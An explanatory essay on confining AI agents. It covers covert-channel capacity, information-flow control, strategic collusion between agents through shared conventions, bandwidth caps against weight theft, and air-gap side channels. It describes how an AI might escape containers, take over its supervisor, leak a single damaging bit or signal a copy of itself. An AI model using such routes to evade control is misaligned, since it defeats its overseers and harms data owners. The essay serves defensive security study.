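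Formal methods were also expensive and could make systems impractical. The Purdue notes quote an awards speech by Dorothy Denning, a pioneer of information-flow theory. She had helped design a secure database called SeaView, which had to store several versions of the same entry at different levels of secrecy to satisfy the mathematics. This convinced her that security models "could lead to dreadful systems that nobody would ever use". She then saw the computer company Digital spend years and millions of dollars on a highly secure system and cancel it in 1990 because the expected sales did not justify the cost.

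Strict noninterference would make a confined AI useless, because nothing it did could affect what anyone outside saw. The variant that the seL4 team proved is more promising because it could ensure that an AI's output reaches people only through a checkpoint, although it could not ensure good decisions at the checkpoint.

### What AI agents break by design

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes sandboxing an AI agent as the confinement problem applied to agents. However, developers of useful agents deliberately give up several of Lampson's requirements.

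Memory is the clearest case. A language model on its own is close to memoryless, because answering a question does not change its weights. Developers add memory so that an agent can continue yesterday's work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes both arrangements. Its chatbot runs code in a container whose files last only for the session, which limits both the damage it can do and the work it can take on. In other products, a growing share of what the agent reads at the start of a session comes from earlier sessions, including saved notes and the user's own folders. An instruction that an attacker plants there is read again every time the agent starts. An agent with internet access could also read a note written in a sealed session, which is essentially the leak that Lampson's requirement was meant to prevent.

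Agents cannot follow the rule of total isolation either. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents' code, lists model services, package registries and documentation servers among the things that agents legitimately need to contact. The remaining rule, transitivity, would require the developer to either confine or trust every tool the agent calls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox does not give complete protection if the agent can reach helper tools that run outside it.

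Developers sometimes have good reasons to put tools outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved some of its desktop agent's tools out of the virtual machine, a simulated computer that serves as the agent's sandbox, partly because they were hard to audit there and partly because some needed to work with other programs on the user's computer. Tools on other companies' servers are harder to trust because their owners can change them after the user approves them.

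*Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents, follows transitivity more closely. It puts the model, its tools, its memory and any processes it starts inside one boundary, and assumes all of them may be hostile. But leading models usually run on their developers' servers, so the agent has to send its data there to work. *Kairos* therefore treats the connection to the model's provider as internal and assumes the provider is not helping the attacker. In Lampson's terms, the customer has to trust the service's owner, even though confinement was meant to keep the data from that owner.

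Lampson worried in 1973 that the supervisor might overlook a channel. With an AI agent, the supervisor might also come under attack. *Airlock* (2026) cites evidence that agents have exploited software flaws to escape containers and virtual machines, and points out that an agent that takes over its supervisor can bypass the rules or alter the logs. Its design therefore puts the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, and relies on the hardware to keep them apart even if the agent takes over the operating system beneath them.

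Developers still use a weaker form of masking when they list the websites an agent may contact. The list limits where the agent's messages can go but not what they contain. Anthropic learned of one case in which its desktop agent sent a user's files to an outsider through an approved address. It now treats approving an address as granting every function the agent can reach there.

Information-flow control comes closer to what Lampson wanted, because it follows the data. The system labels each piece of data with the people who may read it, and passes that label on to anything the agent makes from the data. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents, applies the basic rule that data may leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. If an agent has read the salary file, it can't email a summary to someone outside the payroll department. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further.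 It defines a small programming language for agents and gives a machine-checked proof that every program written in it satisfies an information-flow guarantee, which also covers agents that write and run their own code.

The labels tend to spread because nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's reply depended on the salary file. A cautious system must therefore treat the whole reply as confidential, along with whatever the agent writes next. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can quickly become too restrictive for this reason. The "formal flows" of the older tools were a similar problem, since those tools also assumed a leak wherever they could not rule one out. A common remedy is to have one model read the untrusted material while a second, which never sees it, plans the work.

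Another remedy is to relax the rule. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) includes a permissive policy that lets an agent send data to an unauthorised reader if no untrusted material has influenced the decision to send it. This policy is reasonable when the danger is an outsider who plants instructions in a web page, but it offers no protection against a misaligned AI, which might decide to leak the data on its own.

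For ordinary software, Van Vleck had instead suggested examining each program for hidden malicious code before letting it handle secrets. Schroeder de Witt argues that certifying AI agents this way is difficult because they learn their behaviour from experience and nobody has a complete specification to check them against. He concludes that removing every covert channel is practically impossible once the agents are capable enough.

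Lampson's rules did not depend on knowing what the confined program would do, so some of them still work for an agent that has no specification. A supervisor can withhold a file or fix a time slot without understanding the agent. Closing a channel is hardest when the agent composes output that nobody else could have written, such as a report or a piece of software. For those channels, developers are left with Lampson's less demanding alternative of limiting how much gets through.

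## How much harm a narrow channel can do

Lampson's less demanding alternative was to leave the covert channels open but bound their capacity. A channel's capacity is the greatest rate at which it can carry information reliably, in bits per second or bits per use. The customer then knows how much of her data could leak at most, even if she never learns whether any did.

### Measuring a leak

The payroll service's bill shows how to calculate the most a channel can leak. If the bill can take only N values, it can carry at most log₂ N bits, because the service's owner learns only which of those values was charged. Suppose the customer will accept any price from $500.00 to $510.23. That range contains 1,024 amounts, so each bill can leak up to 10 bits, and a year of monthly bills can leak up to 120. If recording one salary takes 10 bits, the service would need almost 42 years to leak the salaries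 of 500 employees this way.

Halving the number of acceptable prices removes only one bit from each bill. If the customer accepts only whole dollars, the 11 remaining amounts can still carry about 3.5 bits, and the customer would have to fix the price to reduce that to zero.

Noise slows a channel without closing it, and information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, shows by how much. Take a channel that carries a 0 or a 1 and flips it with probability p. Its capacity in bits per use is

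C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If the channel flips 40% of its bits, the formula gives 1 − 0.529 − 0.442, or about 0.029 bits per use. A long message would therefore need at least 34 uses of the channel for every bit. If the channel flips 49%, the message would need about 3,500 uses per bit. The capacity reaches zero only at 50%, when the output has no relation to the input.

These figures apply to long messages with efficient codes. A sender with only one bit to send has to use the channel less efficiently. If she repeats the bit 101 times through the channel that flips 40% of its bits, and the receiver takes the majority value, he will be wrong about 2% of the time. Adding noise to a channel therefore delays the message, and whether the delay is long enough depends on how much the sender needs to send.

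### How slow is slow enough

US Department of Defense agencies had to use the Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), better known as the Orange Book, when they evaluated the security of computers that handled classified information. To earn one of its three highest ratings, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each one they found, though for the lowest of the three they had to search only for storage channels.

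The Orange Book's guideline on covert channels counted a rate above 100 bits per second as high. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a computer did not seem secure if secrets could leave it as fast as its ordinary output. Channels slower than one bit per second were acceptable in most settings. The guideline also recommended that, where possible, systems be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could detect a serious leak and deal with it.

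These thresholds were based on the equipment of the time and the cost of doing better, not on an estimate of how much damage a leak could do. A channel of just under one bit per second can carry about 10,800 characters a day, which is several pages of text. The thresholds no longer have official force. The US standards agency NIST lists the Department of Defense's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), the set of manuals that includes the Orange Book, as withdrawn in 2000 and available for historical purposes only.

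The guideline assumed that a slower channel is a smaller threat. How far that is true depends on the size of the secret:

| What the sender transmits | Size | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit per 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 1 bit | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 2.6 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 43 minutes |
| A sentence of 100 characters | 800 bits | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
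| A one-terabyte AI model | 8 trillion bits | 2,500 years | 250,000 years | 2.5 million years |

Stealing a large AI model would take longer than a human lifetime through a channel with a data rate the Orange Book considered high. But a yes-or-no answer could leak in a little over ten seconds, even through a channel so slow that the book didn't recommend recording its use.

### Using a model's size to protect it

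AI developers have begun to use the size of their models to protect them from theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The weights are so large that a thief must either take a long time to copy them out or cause unusual traffic, which the company's security systems can block. Anthropic considered the limits more experimental than most of its other security measures, which followed established practice elsewhere. It hoped eventually to set them so low that copying the weights unnoticed would be very difficult even for an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of its systems. Introducing the limits had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving, much as Lampson's supervisor would have to list its channels.

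Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that the limits make copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The company did not claim that its security would stop state-sponsored hackers who specifically targeted it, or employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights.

Anthropic has since reduced the number of open paths as well as their speed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, reports that Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so data can leave only by routes that someone has chosen to open. By then the company was also worried about its own models hacking their way out. It asks outside organisations that test the hacking abilities of its unreleased models to use sandboxes that, by default, can connect only to the service that runs the model.

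Disconnecting the weights from outside networks altogether would go further. In a May 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon.

Bandwidth limits are well suited to preventing theft of a model's weights because the weights are so much larger than the text the model writes. Suppose a company's model answers a million questions a day at about 2,000 characters each, which comes to about two gigabytes of text. If the company capped outgoing traffic at two gigabytes a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 500 days to copy a terabyte of weights.

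### The strategic confinement problem

Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting how much information leaks through a channel may not limit the harm when the parties at both ends are intelligent. He calls this the strategic confinement problem. He thinks designers often assume that an "information-theoretic" guarantee, which limits the number of leaked bits, also provides a "harm-theoretic" one, which limits the damage.

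Suppose a company is thinking of buying a rival and gives its files to another firm's AI agent. A second agent at that firm receives the bill and can trade shares. The company cannot check the exact amount, but it will accept only two prices.

The argument begins with the bill, a channel that the customer company cannot close. Because the company cannot calculate the bill itself, the only limit on leaks it can guarantee is the channel's capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages. Here that limit is one bit per bill, out of files that may contain billions of bits.

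The next premise is that both agents are strategic, meaning they can reason about what to send and how to interpret what arrives. They also share knowledge of the world, which gives them what game theorists call Schelling points, choices that stand out so clearly that people can settle on them without discussion. For example, two friends who lose each other at a railway station might both wait under the main clock.

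The files must also contain a fact that is short but damaging. Schroeder de Witt describes such a fact as having low entropy. Entropy is roughly the average number of bits needed to report something, so a yes-or-no fact has an entropy of at most one bit. His examples include whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. In the takeover files, the obvious example is whether the purchase will go ahead.

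If both agents recognise that fact as the one worth sending, choosing it uses none of the channel's capacity, and the bill has to carry only the answer. One bit leaks, as the company's guarantee allowed. The second agent can now buy the rival's shares before the news is public, which may drive up the price the company has to pay.

Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that this is only compression, with shared knowledge serving as a codebook the agents already have. He agrees that it is, in a sense, and that Lampson's kind of confinement already allowed for any code. His concern is that the agents can choose to preserve whatever will do the most damage when they compress the message.

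He contrasts this with an ordinary program, saying there is no reason it would send a credit score rather than an arbitrary fragment of the record. This seems to understate the risk from ordinary programs, since the owner of a program like Lampson's could easily have written it to send the credit score. A small leak was therefore never safe against a malicious programmer. With strategic agents, the most damaging fact can leak even if nobody planned it or knew beforehand what the files would contain.

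### Why AI agents may fit the argument

Agents can often learn to cooperate using any of several equally good conventions, and chance events in training may determine which one they adopt. Schroeder de Witt points out that an overseer who cannot repeat the training generally cannot predict the convention. The overseer also cannot easily train the agents not to cooperate in harmful ways, because it is difficult to specify a goal that rewards cooperation but excludes every harmful use of it. Research on hidden messages in text suggests that capable language models may be able to communicate in ways that are very difficult for a monitor to detect.

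These problems may become worse as AI improves, because the planning and understanding of what others know that make AI useful at work are also what a strategic sender needs. Schroeder de Witt argues that better AI would not help overseers as much, since it would mostly make them better at monitoring channels and reducing their capacity. That does little good if a tiny remaining capacity is enough to cause the harm. This argument is convincing for small secrets like the takeover, but better monitoring of outgoing traffic would still make it harder to steal a terabyte of weights.

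### When a limit on leakage does limit harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm if the designer can also establish any one of three facts:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties do not share enough knowledge for a harmful fact to stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

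The condition on capacity explains why limiting bandwidth is a reasonable way to protect weights. A thief generally needs most of a model's weights before they are of any use. That means taking trillions of bits, and a realistic limit can keep the leak far below that. Schroeder de Witt accepts the older reasoning in such cases. When the harm depends on a single yes or no, however, the designer has to keep total leakage below one bit across every message the parties will ever exchange.

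This condition rules out reliable disclosure, but it does not rule out harm. Suppose the takeover is equally likely to happen or not, and the first agent can send one bit through a channel that has a 40% chance of flipping it. The capacity is about 0.029 bits, far below the secret's one bit of entropy, so the condition holds. Yet the second agent can guess correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%. Over many takeovers, a trader with that advantage could make a great deal of money. Elsewhere in the same note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter standard: the channel should carry almost no information about the harmful fact. For a strategic sender, he says, this amounts to removing the channel.

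### What one bit is worth to its receiver

Computer scientists already knew that the number of leaked bits is a poor measure of harm. The field of quantitative information flow judges a leak by how much it helps an adversary with a particular goal. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this, and also that the field has studied adversaries who adapt. He sees a difference in that the analyst specifies the adversary's aims in those models, whereas strategic agents can choose for themselves which fact to send, using shared knowledge that their overseer lacks. He presents his argument as a new reading of the confinement problem, not a new theory of communication.

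The difference is smaller than it may seem, because an analyst who does not know the adversary's aims can look for a bound that holds for all of them. Quantitative information flow provides one. If a message can take only N values, it can multiply the damage that a receiver expects to do by at most N, provided that a wrong guess leaves the receiver no worse off. This is because a receiver with no message could pick one of the N possible messages at random and act as if it had arrived. She would pick the one that would have been sent 1/N of the time, so she could expect to do at least 1/N of the damage she would expect to do with the message.

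By this bound, one leaked bit can at most double the expected damage. Suppose an outsider has one chance to guess an access code with a billion possibilities. One bit raises her chance of guessing right from one in a billion to two in a billion, which hardly matters. If she is instead guessing whether a takeover will happen, one bit can raise her chance from 50% to 100%. Her chance doubles in both cases, but the increase is far larger in the second because she started with a much better chance.

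The proviso about wrong guesses matters because a trader who buys shares without any information may lose money if the takeover falls through, so she may decide not to trade at all. A reliable bit then more than doubles the damage, because without it there would have been none. A one-bit leak is therefore most dangerous when the risk of being wrong is all that stops someone outside from acting.

### Whether a confined AI has a receiver

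The argument holds only if someone outside can receive the signal and act on it, and if very few bits are enough to cause the harm. A confined AI may meet neither condition. In the older literature, the AI is a lone superintelligence with no ally listening outside. It would have to persuade someone, which usually takes at least a few sentences, so limiting the length of its messages would be a real obstacle. Proposals to restrict an oracle AI to short answers rely partly on this.

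The case for concern is much stronger when an AI agent handles confidential data that someone outside wants. An attacker who can plant instructions in what the agent reads could tell it which fact to send, so the two would not need a Schelling point. Many secrets in a bank or a hospital are answers to yes-or-no questions, which one bit can reveal. A company that uses agents for such work should not rely much on a limit of a few bits per message.

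Finally, the receiver could be another AI, perhaps a copy of the same model. Developers now run many copies of a model at once, and the same things may well stand out to copies with the same training. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models settled on common conventions in coordination games, but also preliminary work suggesting that agents acting independently coordinate reliably only under favourable conditions, such as repeated interaction or access to shared material. Shared training is therefore some evidence that two copies could understand each other, but it doesn't establish that they could do so through a narrow channel on the first attempt.

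The copy outside would also have to be able to observe the channel and be willing and able to cause harm. An AI like that would be dangerous even without a signal. If it had nothing to lose by acting, one bit from the confined AI could at most double the expected damage. If it was holding back for fear of being caught, a signal that nobody was watching could matter much more. Either way, restricting the AI outside would probably reduce the risk more than narrowing the channel further.

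To limit harm directly, Schroeder de Witt suggests changing agents' incentives and controlling what they know in common, but he admits it is far from clear what tools could do the latter. Limiting what the receiver can do is easier. In the takeover example, the supplier could forbid the agent that receives the bill from trading shares, which would make the leaked bit much less useful. Securities law takes a similar approach with people by punishing those who trade on inside information, rather than relying only on bankers to keep it secret.

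## Air gaps, Faraday cages and what they let through

Physical isolation is meant to remove a channel rather than limit its capacity. Two methods are the air gap and the Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that weakens electromagnetic fields passing through it. Governments and companies used both to keep secrets long before AI confinement became a practical concern, so there is a record of how these barriers fail.

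### What an air gap removes and what it leaves

To create an air gap, an administrator unplugs the cables that lead to outside networks and disables or removes the wireless hardware. The isolated system may be a single computer or many computers that connect only to one another. Nobody on the internet can then send it a command, and no program on it can open an internet connection, however many flaws its software has. A sandbox with its internet access switched off gives a weaker guarantee, because the machine running it is usually still on a network. The OpenAI model that reached another company's database in 2026 started in such a sandbox.

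South Korea has tried separating networks on a national scale. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) reports that government departments began to separate their working networks from the internet in 2008, and that banks finished doing so at their headquarters and branches in 2015. The policy's term, "network separation", covers separation by software as well as true air gaps. The government and the financial authorities reported that security incidents fell significantly afterwards. They were judging their own policy, but the claim is believable because so many attacks arrive over the internet. Attackers still broke into the defence ministry in 2016.

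An isolated computer still needs data, software, electricity and staff, and all of these cross the boundary. People usually carry files in and out on USB drives or disks. In Lampson's terms, a drive that goes back and forth is a storage channel. Each transfer has to wait for someone to carry the drive, but one drive can hold an entire AI model.

The computer also cannot download its own updates, so an administrator has to carry them in and install them by hand. If she falls behind, the computer keeps flaws that have been fixed elsewhere, and an intruder who gets in may spread more easily than on an ordinary network. Someone may also have tampered with the updates, or with new hardware, before they arrived. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) lists such supply-chain attacks among the ways into isolated networks, along with removable media, configuration errors and the deception of staff.

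Most isolated computers are also still connected to the outside world by one cable, the power line. Staff can defeat an air gap without much technical skill. One of Guri's examples is Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013 after reportedly copying classified files onto portable storage.

Instead of carrying files across the gap by hand, some organisations use a data diode, a device that physically limits data to one direction. An intelligence agency uses an inward diode to receive reports without letting secrets out. A power company might use an outward one so that engineers at head office can read a station's gauges but hackers cannot send it commands. Neither direction solves the problem of confining an AI, because an inward diode would block its answers as well as its leaks, and an outward one would let its answers out regardless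 of what they contained.

### How a Faraday cage works

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio waves because changing currents radiate, and removing the network hardware doesn't stop this. The usual remedy is to put the equipment in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure of the type that the physicist Michael Faraday built in 1836. He lined a room with metal foil, let an electrostatic generator discharge against the outside, and detected no charge inside.

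The enclosure works because metal contains electrons that are free to move. An electric field pushes them until the field they create cancels the original one. A changing magnetic field drives circulating currents, called eddy currents, whose magnetic field opposes the change. A radio wave consists of both kinds of field, so a metal wall reflects most of the wave and absorbs much of what remains. This happens whether the wave comes from outside or from a computer inside.

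How much the wall absorbs depends on its thickness compared with the skin depth, the distance over which the field in the metal falls to about 37% of its strength at the surface. For a good conductor, the skin depth is

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ)),

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency of the field and μ is the metal's magnetic permeability, a measure of how strongly it responds to magnetic fields. Raising the frequency a hundredfold makes the skin depth ten times smaller. In copper it is about 8.5 millimetres at 60 Hz, the frequency of American mains electricity, and about 2 micrometres at 1 GHz, a frequency typical of mobile phones.

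Engineers express the weakening, or attenuation, in decibels (dB). Every 20 dB divides the strength of the field by ten. One skin depth of metal absorbs about 8.7 dB and the losses add up, so a wall of thickness t absorbs about 8.7 × t/δ. For copper foil a tenth of a millimetre thick, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, this gives:

| Frequency | Skin depth in copper | Loss within the foil |
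|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz | 8.5 mm | 0.1 dB |
| 100 kHz | 0.21 mm | 4 dB |
| 1 MHz | 0.065 mm | 13 dB |
| 100 MHz | 0.0065 mm | 133 dB |
| 1 GHz | 0.0021 mm | 420 dB |

These figures leave out reflection, which adds to the protection against radio waves. No real room achieves 420 dB, because leakage at the joints limits the shielding long before the metal does. For magnetic fields at 60 Hz, however, the metal is the limit. The foil absorbs only about 1% of the field's strength, and matching its absorption at 1 MHz would take copper 13 millimetres thick on every side. Eddy currents around the whole enclosure help somewhat, more in a large room than in a small box. They do nothing against a steady magnetic field, which is why a compass still works inside a Faraday cage.

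A thin cage therefore stops radio waves and cancels slow electric fields, but it barely weakens slow magnetic ones. Blocking those requires a different metal. Iron conducts less well than copper, but its permeability is so much higher that its skin depth at 60 Hz is only about 0.2 millimetres. Alloys such as mu-metal draw the magnetic field in and lead it around the enclosed space. Their permeability drops when the field is very weak or very strong, so engineers who need good magnetic shielding often nest several shells.

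Openings are a weak point in any cage, because a hole lets through waves that are short compared with its size. The waves in a microwave oven, about 12 centimetres long, cannot get through the small holes in the door's metal screen, but light can, so the cook can see the food. Even a narrow gap along the edge of a cage door can leak badly, because the leakage depends mostly on the gap's length.

Cables are often worse, because a wire that runs through the wall can pick up a signal on one side and radiate it on the other, however thick the metal is. Hospitals face this problem in reverse when they shield MRI rooms to keep radio noise out of the images. The electricity supply, air conditioning and fire sprinklers all have to enter these rooms through special filters. Optical fibre avoids part of the problem because glass does not conduct electricity.

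A cage is little help against sound, vibration or heat, and a mesh cage does not block light.

### Signals that cross the gap

Researchers have spent years looking for signals that isolated computers can be made to send. Guri, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has demonstrated many of them. All are covert channels in Lampson's sense. The table gives rough figures for each class, based mainly on the survey by Park and colleagues.

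| Signal | Rate | Range | What the receiver needs | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | About 1 bit per second to several million | Usually a few metres | An antenna nearby | Shielding |
| Light | A few to hundreds of bits per second | Up to tens or hundreds of metres | A camera or sensor with a clear view | Blocking the view |
| Sound | 0.1 to 100 bits per second | About 10 metres | A microphone nearby | Soundproofing |
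| Magnetic field | 5 to 40 bits per second | 0.1 to 1.5 metres | A magnetic sensor very close by | Distance, magnetic shielding |
| Power line | 1 to 10 bits per second | The length of the wiring | Access to the wiring | Filters |
| Vibration | Less than 1 bit per second | About 2 metres | A motion sensor nearby | Damping |
| Heat | 1 to 8 bits per hour | 0.4 metres | A temperature sensor in the next machine | Moving the machines apart |

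SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) reports that researchers at Shandong University reached a peak radio transmission rate of 8.1 million bits per second, far above earlier results. At that rate, the method could send a one-terabyte AI model in about the time that heat, at its slowest, would take to carry a 256-bit encryption key, which is almost eleven days.

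That weakens the argument that a model's size protects it, because a cap on network traffic does not limit a signal that travels outside the network. Stealing a model this way would still be difficult. The peak rate would have to hold for eleven days with a receiver in range, and the method relies on a display, which the servers that run large models usually lack.

Laboratory figures also generally overstate performance. Park and colleagues note that this research assumes harmful software is already running on the isolated computer and nothing interferes with the signal on its way to the receiver. They expect considerably lower performance in practice, where the sender has to avoid notice and cope with noise and obstacles, and sending the data may take anywhere from minutes to days.

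Experiments have confirmed that slow magnetic fields can carry data from a computer out through a thin Faraday cage, but researchers have received it from a metre and a half away at most. A locked door that kept phones and other devices several metres from the computer would have prevented this and cost less than a thicker cage.

No countermeasure covers every class. Guri notes that equipment for detecting suspicious emissions raises many false alarms, because ordinary computers and screens emit similar signals all the time. Malware with enough control of the computer can get around software on it that watches for misuse. Removing components works better, but a computer without speakers cannot play sound, and few organisations will accept many such losses. According to SC Media, the most important precaution is to keep malware off the computer.

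The people confining an AI cannot take that precaution, because they installed the program they are worried about. The hard part for a spy is getting software onto an isolated machine, and a confined AI is already on one. It would still need enough control over the hardware to produce a signal, which an ordinary sandbox might prevent.

The AI would also need a receiver. A visitor's phone can serve as one only if somebody has installed the right software on it. Most of these channels also work in only one direction, so the AI couldn't tell whether anyone had received its signal. Physical signals are therefore mainly a danger when the AI has an accomplice outside, human or artificial. Without one, the AI would do better to try to influence the people who read its answers.

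### What real intruders have used

Spies have crossed air gaps with USB drives, a much simpler method than radio or heat. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 sets of malicious software then known to target air-gapped networks, some of which appeared 15 years apart. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET found no case that used covert physical signals; some had been alleged, but nobody had publicly disclosed a peer-reviewed one.

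Most of these tools let attackers work from a distance. The attackers infected a computer with an internet connection, then relied on staff to carry drives between it and the isolated computers. In rarer cases no connected computer was involved, and someone on site seems to have handled the drive deliberately. About half of the tools could only send information out, so the attackers could not send new instructions once the software was inside.

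The most famous of the 17 is Stuxnet, which struck an Iranian nuclear facility and became public in 2010. It reportedly got in on a USB drive and then sabotaged the facility's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. ESET classes even Stuxnet as partly a spying tool, because it collected information about engineering projects on the machines it infected. But the sabotage did not depend on sending data out, so a barrier that blocked only outgoing data would not have prevented it.

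Malware that could cross air gaps existed before Stuxnet. SecurityWeek dates a sample of one such tool, USBStealer, to 2005, nine years before anyone publicly described the tool in detail. In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz infected a classified US military network, and the Department of Defense responded by banning removable flash drives.

Later cases fit the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group that used infected USB drives to target isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019. Between 2022 and 2024, the group attacked a government organisation in a European Union country with a second set of tools. ESET thought it quite unusual for one group to produce two such toolsets in five years, because breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected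 one.

*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (2026), by the security researcher Seongsu Park, describes a campaign that his company, Zscaler, discovered in December 2025 and linked to a group backed by North Korea. Rewterz's *APT37 Targets Air-Gapped Systems via USB-Based Malware Campaign* (2026) identifies USB as the route in that campaign too. Guri's 2024 review covers signals demonstrated in the laboratory as well as real breaches, which involve drives, tampered software and insiders.

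This record is probably incomplete, because security companies discover much new malware through reports that their customers' computers send automatically, and isolated computers send none. ESET calls this a significant blind spot, and several of the 17 tools were active for years before anyone exposed them. A leak by radio or light would be even harder to discover, since it leaves no drive for an investigator to examine.

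Even so, ESET's advice to deal with drives before exotic signals seems right, and it applies to AI as well. A one-terabyte drive carries as much data in one trip as the fastest laboratory signal could send in eleven days. It also needs no planted receiver, because an employee will plug it in.

### Isolating an AI that fills a data centre

Researchers who have considered an air gap for AI recommend it only as one layer of protection. *The AGI Containment Problem* says that limiting a data centre's physical connections can help keep an AI off the internet, but at significant cost to the developers. It also warns that developers may create connections by accident while working around technical problems, and that an AI might signal to outsiders by adjusting details of its computation. When the paper appeared in 2016, the main users of technology to suppress radio emissions were military.

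The paper lists several things a container should do that an air gap cannot, besides protecting the test results and the monitoring. One is to allow a secure reset that returns the hardware to a clean state after each test. Otherwise, an AI that had altered a machine's firmware could leave behind something that might get out months later, when someone moved the machine to an ordinary network. Another is to stop experiments that share hardware from passing information to each other, which an air gap cannot do because the experiments are on the same side of it.

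In their later guidelines, Babcock and colleagues list physical isolation alongside four kinds of software barrier: safe programming languages, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines and instruction-by-instruction emulation of a processor. They advise developers to combine as many kinds as they can, because tools of the same kind tend to have the same weaknesses. They found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. An air gap is useful because it does not depend on this software being free of bugs, so an AI that breaks out of its virtual machine still has no internet connection.

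They also expected that a powerful AI would need many computers at once, most likely a cluster inside a single data centre, with machines that connect to one another but not to the internet. Each machine would run the untrusted AI and a more privileged program that enforces the rules on it. They warned that existing sandboxing tools were not made for clusters and would need careful adaptation. They also worried about graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, because the software that controls them is complicated and needs deep access to the machine. In 2017 they were not sure how best to reduce this risk.

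When a model runs across a whole data centre, the air gap has to surround the whole data centre. This is more complicated than isolating a single computer, because the building also contains storage systems, cooling controls, power management and technicians' laptops, and someone has to decide whether each is inside or outside the gap. If the cooling system is inside, its manufacturer can no longer monitor it remotely, and if it is outside, it can't be cabled to the AI's machines, even if a shared network would be more convenient.

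Isolation also slows daily work. Engineers have to travel to the site instead of logging in remotely. Suppose a training run fails at night because of a bug in a software package. On a connected cluster, an engineer might install the corrected version from home within minutes. On an isolated one, somebody has to download it, check it, copy it to a drive and carry it in while expensive processors sit idle. Each trip also gives staff a reason to make an exception and leave a cable plugged in. Anthropic built its prototypes of isolated networks to measure this kind of slowdown.

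An air gap also rules out serving a model to customers over the internet. A company can still air-gap a model while training and testing it, or when all its users work inside the isolated site.

A Faraday cage around a data centre would be harder to justify. Hospitals routinely shield single scanner rooms, but a data centre takes in enormous amounts of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Every power cable, pipe and air duct would need a filter or a screen, and every door would need a seal that survived daily use. Since most of the demonstrated signals reach only a few metres, a developer could block many of them with a windowless building, filters on the power supply and a ban on phones and other personal devices near the machines. A cage would be more secure against somebody with a very sensitive antenna. For heavy containment, their strictest level, Babcock and colleagues suggest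 putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible, which has a similar effect to a cage because it keeps receivers away.

### Whom the gap protects

Most air gaps protect something inside from people outside. Guri lists information that organisations might isolate, including medical records, trade secrets, cryptographic keys and government documents, which someone might want to steal. ESET adds voting systems and power grid controls, which someone might want to sabotage. In each case the organisation trusts its own software and fears intruders.

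Air gaps around AI have often been meant to keep data from outsiders. In 2024 Microsoft made a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no connection to the internet. The agencies wanted to use the model on classified material without exposing that material. Such a gap would also stop the model from opening an internet connection, but that is a side effect. Several features of a classified network make it a poor place to confine an AI that might be dangerous.

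An air gap separates an AI from the internet, but not from anything else on its own network. If a power company installed an AI on the isolated network that controls the grid, the gap would keep hackers away from the controls but leave the AI on the same network as them. The grid might be safer if the AI ran on an ordinary office computer with no link to the controls. A developer who wants to confine an AI therefore needs a network with as little as possible on it, whereas organisations usually build isolated networks to protect something valuable.

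Another difference is that classified networks commonly accept information from less secret ones with few checks and mainly examine what goes out. That suits an agency collecting intelligence, but under Yampolskiy's definition, confinement restricts what an AI may learn as well as what it may send. An AI on a classified network could steadily receive facts about the outside world, including about the people who run it.

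Governments vet staff who work with secrets mainly to find out whether they might betray those secrets. But a loyal employee can still act on an AI's bad advice, and on a classified network the people who read that advice may have unusual power to act on it.

An air gap around the machines that store a model's weights blocks both a thief who attacks over the internet and a model that tries to copy itself out that way. A developer can therefore justify much of the expense as ordinary security, without having to convince anyone that its AI is dangerous. It would still have to add measures that defences against theft tend to leave out, such as restrictions on what the model can reach inside the building and checks on the answers that staff carry out of it.

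## Questions and answers: the channel that has to stay open

Even the most tightly confined AI must be able to send out answers, because they are the reason for running it. A person receives those answers, and much of the dispute over whether confinement can work is about what an AI could get that person to do.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers, who proposed watching AI in a virtual world, argued in the same 2010 paper that no such world could be perfectly sealed. His argument starts with three premises:

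1. An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them.
2. At a minimum, people must be able to observe it.
3. Observing it brings information out of its world and into theirs.

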